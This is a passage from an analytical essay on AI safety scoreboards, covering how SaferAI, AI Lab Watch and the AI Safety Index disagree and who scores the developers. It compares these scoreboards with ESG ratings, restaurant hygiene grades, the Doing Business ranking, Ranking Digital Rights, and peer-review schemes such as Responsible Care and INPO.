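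The ceiling for governance is 75%, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt risk committees, internal auditors and similar arrangements from banking or aviation but have mostly not done so. For analysing risks, the ceiling is only 39%. No company has a good method for others to copy, and such methods may not exist yet. Publishing a ranking could plausibly help with governance, but it can't supply missing methods for analysing risks.

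The ceiling probably makes progress look somewhat easier than it is. No company has adopted all the best-scoring commitments together. Taking the highest of 12 scores also tends to pick out any that the researchers set too generously, and adding more companies can raise the ceiling but never lower it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the best score. Stelling and colleagues note that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

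### Why scoreboards disagree

Five developers appear in SaferAI's study, an archived copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) from July of that year, and the latest AI Safety Index.

| Developer | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 0.65 |

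All three put Anthropic first and xAI last. They disagree about the companies in between, and most of all about Meta. (The 20% given earlier for Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch is the figure that SaferAI's researchers quote; the archived copy has 21%.)

AI Lab Watch also uses weighted averages, with seven categories. Risk assessment has the largest weight, 27%, followed by preventing models from scheming against their developers (21%) and contributing to safety research (14%). Google DeepMind scores 21% overall and Meta scores 5%. Safety research provides 3.9 points of Meta's unrounded total of 4.6. Risk assessment and safety research account for more than 11 of the roughly 16 points between the two companies. SaferAI assesses only frameworks and gives no direct credit for either category.

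The two publishers' disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta goes beyond their choice of weights. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead there. Weights do matter in SaferAI's results, where Meta leads by less than a point. Google DeepMind would lead if the treatment of risks made up about a third of SaferAI's total instead of a quarter.

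Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement in much more detail in finance, where agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability that a borrower will default, but people disagree about what good ESG performance is. Safety at an AI developer is more like ESG performance in this respect.

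To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a rating, and divided the disagreement into scope, measurement and weights. Scope is what an agency chooses to rate, so one may include a company's lobbying while another leaves it out. Measurement is how an agency assesses a given topic. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weights are how much each topic counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

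If AI scoreboards behave similarly, arguing about weights will not bring their scores much closer together. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch seem to differ on Meta mostly because of scope. Scoreboards may also disagree over measurement. The AI Safety Index's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, but they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order. The comparison is imperfect because both companies had updated their frameworks by then and the gap between them is small on both scoreboards.

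Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers accounted for the company and category being scored. Similarly, an AI Safety Index reviewer who already thinks well of Anthropic might read an ambiguous entry about it more favorably than a similar entry about xAI. Outsiders can't test for this because the individual grades are confidential.

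The three AI scoreboards correlate more closely than the ESG agencies' ratings do, at least on these five companies, with correlations of 0.72, 0.87 and 0.94 between the columns of the table. With so few companies, one revised score could change these figures a lot, and the AI Safety Index shares some material with the other two. But a reader can still be fairly confident about which companies are near the top and which are near the bottom. Similarly, Berg and colleagues observe that ESG agencies rarely give opposite verdicts on a company, but differ enough to make it difficult to distinguish leaders from average performers.

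In a later article on ESG ratings, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against having all publishers adopt a single method. They think a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. They also say that noisy ratings still contain useful information. Both points probably apply to AI, where publishers have had only a few years to work out what to measure. But using different methods gives companies mixed signals. Meta could conclude from SaferAI's ratings that it has caught up with Google DeepMind, and from AI Lab Watch's that it has barely started.

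### A scorer's doubts about his own numbers

AI Lab Watch depended on one person's judgement more than any of the other scoreboards. Stein-Perlman chose the actions he thought companies should take, graded the companies on them, and weighted each action by how important he considered it. In May 2025 Stein-Perlman admitted he was unhappy with the numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, then asked why the site had so many of them and why its design emphasized the scores over the information behind them.

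Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. He wrote that they conveyed real information that a more cautious presentation would not, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing what made them useful. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, added that without numbers visitors would face a huge amount of prose, and that the scores helped them find where companies differed most.

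Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. That is a fair question about any scoreboard. In the Transparency Index, 37 means that a company satisfied 37 of the 100 indicators. SaferAI has a written definition for each level of a criterion, but an overall score of 37% combines 65 criteria. On AI Lab Watch, 37% would mean that a company had earned 37% of the credit available for actions that Stein-Perlman considered important. None of these numbers is a probability, and a score of 40% does not mean that a company is twice as safe as one that scores 20%.

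Stein-Perlman's defence still works for large differences. On AI Lab Watch, Anthropic scored 44% for risk assessment and Meta scored 1%, so a reader knows where to look and roughly what to expect there. But Anthropic's 3% for preventing scheming and OpenAI's 2% are too close to justify any conclusion about which company is doing better.

### Who the scorers are

Scoring depends heavily on judgement, so it matters whether the scorers have a stake in the result. SaferAI helped to write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then scored it. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their paper. G42 came third of the 12, with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

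A company that takes advice from SaferAI is likely to write the kind of framework that SaferAI thinks is good, so G42 could have scored well without favouritism. Its result is therefore weak evidence that it reached a high standard by itself. G42's result also raises the peer ceiling. It scored 90% for having a management-level risk committee, and the next best company, Meta, scored 25%. Leaving G42 out on that criterion alone would lower the ceiling by about one point, and most of the gap between 18% and 54% would remain.

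The Transparency Index had a different problem. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job at Google, one of the companies it scored, in October 2025, two months before the index came out. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised all the scores before he started and that he took no part afterwards. Another author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed his contributions. Two people also scored each decision, which limits how much any one person could affect the results, and Google finished among the companies in the middle. The disclosure would be more useful if it also included the date when Klyman and Google began discussing the job, since they could have done so during scoring.

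The team's AI agent ran on Claude, made by Anthropic, and gathered evidence on Anthropic and five other developers. The team does not report any sign of bias, and people reviewed everything the agent found, but they would have had more difficulty noticing anything it left out.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the reviewers do have opinions about policy. Sneha Revanur, for instance, leads Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators concerns how companies respond to proposed regulation. People who know enough to grade AI developers will usually have views on them, and the institute concedes that its reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Having seven reviewers helps offset this influence, as long as their views differ.

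Publishing the reasons for each score lets outsiders check for bias. SaferAI has released the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so a critic who suspects that it was generous to G42 can compare the reasons for G42's 65 scores with those for Meta's.

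## How a published score can put pressure on a company

The publisher of a scoreboard cannot impose formal penalties such as fines or blocked releases, so any pressure has to come from customers, investors, staff, journalists, legislators, rival companies or the developer's own managers.

### Who could act on a low score

A low score can lead customers to buy elsewhere if they see it when choosing, care about what it measures and have an acceptable alternative. AI developers' customers usually have alternatives, because several companies sell models of similar ability, but they have less reason to care about a developer's risk controls than diners have to care about a restaurant's hygiene. A diner who ignores a bad hygiene grade risks food poisoning, whereas a business that buys a model from a developer with weak controls on biological risks bears very little of that risk itself. Customers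 will probably take more interest in scores that describe the product. For example, a bank that offers a chatbot to the public would want to know how cheaply somebody could get past its safeguards, which FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates.

Investors will press a company over a poor safety score only if they expect poor safety to cost them money or have a policy of avoiding badly rated companies, and they need enough power to be heard. In 2023 Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on privacy and free expression, supported shareholder proposals at Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon. But the founders of Meta and Alphabet control most of the votes at their companies, so a proposal they oppose cannot pass, though it can embarrass them. Investors in privately held developers may have better access to managers, but they would probably use it to press for safety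 only if they expected lawsuits, regulation or a scandal.

Staff may have the most leverage, since few people can do the work and several companies want to hire them. But a score can influence them only if they learn something new from it. Job candidates could learn a lot from the AI Safety Index's grading sheets, while current employees often know more than the publisher does. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic. He acted on what he had seen inside the company rather than on a published score.

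Journalists rarely have direct power over a company, but the other groups hear about most scores through them. Journalists need a result that is new, simple and credible. Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher at Temple University, argues in *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (Ranking Digital Rights, 2022) that newsrooms with shrinking budgets can use ready-made evidence of who is misbehaving, and that numbers from a rigorous index look more objective than an activist's complaint. AI scoreboards meet these conditions fairly well, as the coverage of the July 2026 grades showed. A headline has room for a letter grade but not for the details that would justify it.

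Legislators can turn an indicator into a legal duty, and a company may improve voluntarily to avoid that, but only if the threat is believable. It is more believable in the European Union and California, which have already legislated on safety frameworks, than in places where no bill is likely to pass.

A published score can also put pressure on a company through its rivals, if companies compare themselves with each other. A developer with a better grade can mention it to customers and recruits, and a developer just behind may look for an easy way to catch up. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) looked for this kind of effect in environmental ratings of American companies and found that companies with more rated peers often had lower toxic emissions. This is a correlation, and other differences between industries with many rated companies and those with few may explain it. For AI, the pressure should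 be strongest between companies with similar scores. xAI is so far behind Anthropic that one improvement would do little for its position in the rankings.

A score can also help managers inside the company argue for changes. For example, a safety team that wants to give outside testers more time could point out that a competitor already does so and gets credit for it. This works only if the company has such a team and its leaders listen to it. Outsiders seldom learn about these arguments, so this kind of pressure could be important and still leave almost no public evidence.

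### Environmental ratings and companies at the bottom

Some of the best evidence on investors comes from KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated large companies' social and environmental records for people who wanted to invest responsibly. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) examined whether several hundred rated companies changed their behaviour when KLD expanded the scope of its ratings. Because KLD chose the timing, the companies' own plans were less likely to explain any change that followed.

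Companies that initially received poor environmental ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies that could improve cheaply and companies in highly regulated industries. Chatterji and Toffel had predicted both results, because a company with old, wasteful equipment can often cut pollution at little cost, and a company that deals with regulators all the time gains more from a good reputation. The ratings were officially for investors, but a good part of the companies' motive for improving may have been their relationship with regulators.

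Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) found in *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?* that KLD's "concern" ratings, which mark poor conduct, summarized companies' past environmental performance fairly well. KLD's ratings of environmental "strengths" did not predict future performance. A company marked down for pollution could therefore find the problem in its own figures and fix it.

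Praise from the same agency had the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University of KLD's ratings of corporate philanthropy in the early 1990s. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. One of KLD's founders hoped that other companies would give more in order to qualify, but they did not respond. The companies rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits on average to about 1.5%.

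Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that investors would see generosity as a waste of shareholders' money. Analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, though more slowly. The gap in giving between the two groups had lasted for years before the ratings began, which makes it less likely that the generous companies were returning to normal after a few unusual years. Their giving fell to roughly the level KLD required, so some companies may have learned from the rating that they were doing more than they needed to.

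For AI, this means the audience's preferences matter as well as its power. A top grade could worry a developer's investors if they see long safety tests as a delay. The study is also consistent with Wan and colleagues' suspicion that big developers want to avoid a bad ranking but don't aim for an excellent one, though charity in the 1990s is only loosely comparable to AI safety.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

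Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are a well-known case of published grades changing an industry. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results as a letter grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

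Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined data on every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, restaurants' revenue from confidential tax records, and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, on average.

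Higher scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at how many people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. The basic calculation is called a difference-in-differences:

Effect of grading = (change in Los Angeles) − (change in the rest of California)

The subtraction is meant to remove the effects of anything that affected the whole state, such as a mild summer. Jin and Leslie also compared foodborne illnesses with other digestive illnesses, which cleaner restaurants should not affect. They concluded that grading had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

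Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates that they identified. Legislators evidently do pick up a simple number, though this one was probably wrong.

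Ho and his colleagues had intended to use the result to plan a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999, and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which far outnumber hospital admissions. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before Los Angeles introduced grades. Investigators traced it largely to contaminated eggs, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Illness then fell across the region. In 1998, the salmonella rate dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

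Northern California had mostly escaped the outbreak, so the rest of the state was a poor comparison. Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the estimated effect was about as large as in Los Angeles. The original model also relied on the assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. After Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect was about zero.

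Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion in a reply. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the new rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The re-analysis is more convincing, because Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found nothing significant, and the egg outbreak explains the regional decline without any spillovers.

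Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so grading may still have changed where people ate. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out lenient inspectors as the reason for the higher scores, and without that evidence the scores are much harder to interpret. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier paper by Ho, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found other problems with grading. In New York, inspectors differed so much from one another that the grades were unreliable.

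Better evidence that customers respond comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second. Customers saw this information while choosing where to eat, whereas AI scoreboards are on their publishers' websites, so a person opening a chatbot does not see the developer's grade.

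### Governments competing for a rank

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking was aimed at governments, but it is one of the clearest examples of a score gaining influence without a sanction behind it. The bank had no authority to set countries' rules and only compared how those rules affected a typical business, for example in registering a company or getting a building permit.

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) uses media coverage and data on regulation to argue that governments changed their rules in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to do so. It also reports a survey experiment in which a country's rank influenced how attractive professional investors considered it. The experiment is good evidence that investors paid attention to the ranking, although it measured their opinions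 rather than their investments. The evidence on governments is less conclusive, because a government that wanted to deregulate anyway could have used the ranking as an excuse.

India shows how the pressure worked inside a government. Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of reaching the top 50, and Doshi and colleagues describe an effort across many agencies to improve the country's position. India rose from 142nd in the ranking published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019. The outside ranking gave officials a shared target and a way to compare progress. Many of the changes were also cheap for a government, since a minister can shorten a registration procedure without building anything.

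The ranking's influence also gave countries a reason to care how the bank calculated it. In August 2020 the bank suspended publication after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leadership, at a time when the bank wanted more capital from its member countries. China ranked 78th, and would have ranked 85th without the changes. The bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

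A scoreboard that works will attract this kind of pressure, and its publisher has to be able to resist it. The Future of Life Institute is better placed than the World Bank in one respect, because the companies it grades are not its shareholders. But it depends on them for survey answers, and a developer unhappy with its grade can stop replying.

### Ten years of scoring technology companies

Ranking Digital Rights, which published its first index in 2015, is the closest precedent for AI safety scoreboards. It scores some of the same companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, relies mainly on what they disclose, and has no power to punish them. Rebecca MacKinnon, its only full-time employee in 2013, recalled in an interview with the organization that she wanted a standard that made sense to investors and resembled the other ratings they used. Maréchal (2015) noted in *Ranking Digital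 Rights* that the organization's plan for change did not involve lawsuits or direct campaigns for legislation.

In an account published by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, Ranking Digital Rights reported meaningful improvements at 17 of the 22 companies it had ranked in both 2017 and 2018. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) found that most companies improved again the following year. Neither result was compared with changes at unranked companies, and the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, was pushing companies to say more about privacy during the same period.

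More direct evidence comes from Kogen, whom the project hired to evaluate it in 2018 because the US State Department, one of its funders, required an evaluation. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) draws on the project's internal documents and interviews with companies and campaigning organisations. Of the 22 companies ranked at the time, 15 had discussed their preliminary results with the project's staff, and 11 agreed to an interview. Kogen also interviewed someone from an unranked company. Eight of these 12 people said their companies had changed their disclosure statements to include things the index covered.

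At least seven of the 22 ranked companies said they had responded to the index, a substantial number for a small project with no formal power. Companies that gave interviews were probably more interested in the index than those that did not, and they may have wanted to please its evaluator. The changes they described were changes to documents. Kogen concludes that the index was influencing companies' disclosures, policies and public discussion, but that the extent was unclear.

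Kogen also interviewed 14 campaigning organisations, which ought to have been among the index's main users. Half of them knew about it and considered it highly relevant, but had made only superficial use of it. The data overwhelmed them, because each edition contained more than 10,000 data points and many organisations lacked the time or confidence to analyse them. They wanted the project to pick out the "juiciest" findings and write the stories itself. Kogen thought it would be better to teach them to use the data, since campaigners know best which story they need and when. Often they only had to compare companies on a single indicator. The AI Safety Index's grading sheets could overwhelm campaigners in the same way.

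The digital rights group Access Now used the results to campaign for changes, writing to all 24 ranked companies in October 2019 to ask each to improve in one area. *Stepping up to the challenge* (Oribhabor, 2020) reports that only ten had replied publicly by March 2020.

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the first edition in three years to assess the big technology platforms, describes companies as stagnating and in some cases retreating from transparency. Ten years after the first index, no company scored above 50%, for the third time in a row. Microsoft ranked first with 50%, the same score it had in 2022. Most companies improved somewhat and only two had lower overall scores, so "stagnation" describes the leaders better than the group as a whole.

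Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved most. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ran the index at the time, attributes this to a Chinese government crackdown on the technology sector and pressure from international investors. The companies mostly improved their disclosures about governance. All three remained silent about government demands to remove content or hand over users' data, where openness could have brought them into conflict with the state.

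X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest drop in the index's history. The project had last assessed it just before Elon Musk, who also controls xAI, bought it. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reports that the drop coincided with the company going private and eliminating its human rights team. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and the next one came out in September 2024, too late to be counted in the assessment. After the sale and layoffs, X no longer had public shareholders who could object to a lower score or human rights staff who could cite it in internal arguments. Its years at the top of the ranking did not protect its practices from a new owner who didn't value them.

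Larger companies also retreated, though not as far. Global Voices notes slight declines in Alphabet's and Meta's transparency about targeted advertising, their main source of revenue. Ranking Digital Rights has since left the World Benchmarking Alliance and now operates independently.

### Conditions for a rating to work

Ratings seem to have had the most effect when an audience could act on them, outsiders could measure the outcome, and companies could improve cheaply. AI safety scoreboards only partly meet these conditions.

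| Rating | Who could act on it | Outcome outsiders could measure | Cheap way to improve | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental ratings | Investors and, indirectly, regulators | Pollution | For some companies | Poorly rated companies improved more than others |
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Illness | Cleaning | Scores and revenue responded; effect on illness probably absent or too small to detect |
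| Ease of Doing Business | Investors and political leaders | Rules and procedures | Simplifying procedures | Governments changed rules; the data became a target |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Investors and campaigners, weakly | Mostly disclosures | Rewriting policies | Early gains in disclosure, then little progress among leaders |
| AI safety scoreboards | Staff, legislators and rivals; customers weakly | Mostly disclosures; some test results | Publishing policies and test details | Covered in a later section |

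Staff and legislators have better reasons to care about AI scoreboards than customers and investors, the audiences that made other ratings effective. Customers mostly face too little of the risk themselves, and investors may profit from a faster release. A publisher that wants to influence staff and legislators should probably spend less effort on the overall grade and more on findings they can use, such as which companies let outside testers publish freely.

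The lack of a measurable outcome is a more serious problem. American factories must report their toxic emissions by law, and Californian doctors and laboratories must report salmonella. Researchers could use these records to check whether a rating had done any good, and in Los Angeles the records eventually exposed a mistake that had lasted 16 years. There are no comparable records of harm from AI, and the catastrophes that most concern the scorers may never have happened before. A scoreboard could therefore raise every developer's grade without anyone being able to show that the risk had fallen. FAR.AI's estimates of what an attack would cost are a useful exception, because another group can repeat the tests after a company claims to have improved its safeguards.

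Some indicators also cost far more to improve than others. A developer can publish a whistleblowing policy or name its outside testers for very little. Keeping a profitable model off the market until its safeguards are strong enough could cost a great deal, and it would raise the company's grade in perhaps one or two of the AI Safety Index's six domains.

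## Peer review without sanctions in government and industry

In peer review, the members of a group examine each other, whereas a scoreboard's publisher is an outsider. The reviewers do the same kind of work as the people they review, have no authority over them and will later be reviewed themselves. Governments and industries often use peer review as part of soft coordination, which steers a group through shared goals, indicators and comparison, without binding rules or formal penalties.

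Peers can learn things that an outside rater would miss. Someone who runs a reactor's control room will notice a shift change that a visiting academic might not recognise as careless. Members can also show a peer their worst problems if they trust the peer to keep what they see confidential, whereas a public grade gives members a reason to hide those problems. Reviewers also go home with ideas for their own workplace.

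The same arrangement can make reviewers lenient, because somebody who writes a harsh report this year may receive one next year. Members also share a reputation, so they may prefer to agree that everyone is doing well. If the findings stay secret, nobody outside can tell a strict review from a lenient one. But a shared reputation can also make members stricter, because if one member's accident would hurt all the others, they have good reason to put pressure on the weakest.

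### The open method of coordination

In March 2000, European Union leaders met in Lisbon and adopted a ten-year economic strategy. Much of it concerned employment and social policy, where national governments had kept most of the power to make law, so the leaders endorsed a voluntary procedure called the open method of coordination. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that the EU had already used this procedure for employment policy under the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, before it had a name.

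The leaders described the method in the summit's conclusions, which the Irish parliament reprinted in the Oireachtas *Report on the Lisbon Strategy (Part 2)* (2005). For employment, it worked roughly like this:

1. Governments agreed on common goals with dates. At Lisbon, they aimed to raise the share of working-age people in jobs from 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010, and the share of women from 51% to more than 60%.
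2. They chose indicators, such as the employment rate, so that every country measured the same thing in the same way.
3. Each government wrote a national plan explaining what it would do to meet the goals.
4. The European Commission, the EU's executive, compared the plans and the results in a report.
5. Officials from other countries questioned each plan in closed meetings. Governments could also host seminars where they presented one of their policies to visiting officials and experts.
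6. The governments updated the goals and their plans, and started again.

A government that ignored the goals faced criticism from other governments and, in employment policy, might also receive a non-binding recommendation. The European Commission says its own role is limited to surveillance and that the European Parliament and the Court of Justice play virtually no part.

In its first big evaluation, in 2002, the Commission reported that national employment policies had moved towards the common objectives over five years, although it acknowledged that it could not easily separate the method's effect from that of a growing economy. Two years later, a group led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, reviewed the whole Lisbon strategy and concluded that the open method had fallen far short of expectations. It wanted the Commission to publicly praise the best performers and shame the worst.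 When the EU relaunched the strategy in 2005, the Commission left out the public shaming.

By 2010, about 64% of working-age people in the EU, and about 58% of working-age women, had jobs. The financial crisis explains some of the shortfall, but the EU had not reached 70% before the crisis. These results are weak evidence about the method, because employment depends on many other things and every member state took part, which left no obvious comparison group.

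Researchers therefore looked for the method's influence inside governments. The political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin, one of its best-known defenders, summed up a set of country studies in *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005), which he edited with Philippe Pochet. He argued that the method had put neglected topics on national agendas, made ministries work together and improved official statistics. He found less evidence that governments copied specific policies from each other. More often, they learned by comparing their own record with other countries'. The seminars may not have helped much with copying, because hosts would naturally present policies they were proud of, and visitors heard less about failures.

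Critics doubted that much of this amounted to policy change. National plans often relabelled existing measures to fit the EU's headings. Milena Büchs, who studied Britain and Germany, argued in 2008 that governments used the method selectively to justify reforms they already wanted. Timo Idema and Daniel Kelemen (2006) called it a "fashionable red herring" that had attracted far more scholarly attention than its results deserved.

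Zeitlin replied that selective use can still be influence. A minister who wants more childcare may win an argument with the finance ministry by pointing to a European goal. This counts as influence if the minister would otherwise have lost, but outsiders rarely know whether that was the case, as with the reforms that followed the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. There is fairly good evidence that the method improved information and changed discussions among officials, but only weak evidence that it changed policy. This is not very surprising, because high unemployment in Spain does little harm to the Danish government, so Danish officials had no strong reason to be tough on their Spanish colleagues.

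### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies had a stronger reason to care about each other's conduct. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded by requiring all its members to adopt a programme of conduct codes called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that they appeared in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

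Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions and staff companies needed but not how far they had to cut pollution. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could choose the amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Members could then compare notes and press each other at the association's many meetings. One board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a company, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for falling short.

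*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested two plausible predictions. One was that embarrassment, new norms and shared know-how would make members improve faster than other companies. The other was that bad performers would join for the reputation and then do little. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the second possibility further, using the economists' terms "adverse selection" for the wrong companies joining and "moral hazard" for members neglecting their promises.

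King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they weighted each chemical by how small a spill the law required companies to report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. Then they compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry:

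Relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and branch

A positive number meant that a facility was dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox standardised these numbers, averaged them for each company, and tracked the changes from year to year.

Companies that joined already tended to pollute more than their peers and to work in more polluting branches of the industry. After the programme began, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The two groups had cut their total emissions at about the same rate before 1990, but afterwards the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 for members. Total weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions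 despite improving more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox are cautious about blaming the programme. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for every fixed difference between companies. But that test depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members cut pollution faster; the evidence that it slowed them is weaker. However, later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which tried to correct for the kind of company that chose to join, put members' weighted pollution about 16% above that of comparable plants.

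Economists who compared members' plants with others over the same years estimated that membership did reduce accidents, by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods showed a reduction. Companies may use their peers' advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks, because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

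The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in the 2000s. It told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper at Lenox's university, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to get certificates from independent auditors, the kind of check that King and Lenox had thought might rescue the scheme.

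Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

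The likely reason is that the auditors checked only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, so a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. The American Chemistry Council says in *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance* that members began to report additional figures in 2024, including more data on air emissions. Those figures could give outsiders a better view of conduct than a certificate does.

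### Nuclear power plants and the executives who run them

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other companies with reactors saw that one more accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the main study of INPO's early years.

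INPO sends people to observe work at nuclear plants. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (INPO, 2007), teams of 15 to 20, including staff from other companies' plants, visited each plant about every two years. They watched crews deal with simulated emergencies, examined maintenance and training, and judged whether managers put safety first. The company then received a report and had to commit to specific corrections, which it could expect the next team to check. It also received a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced).

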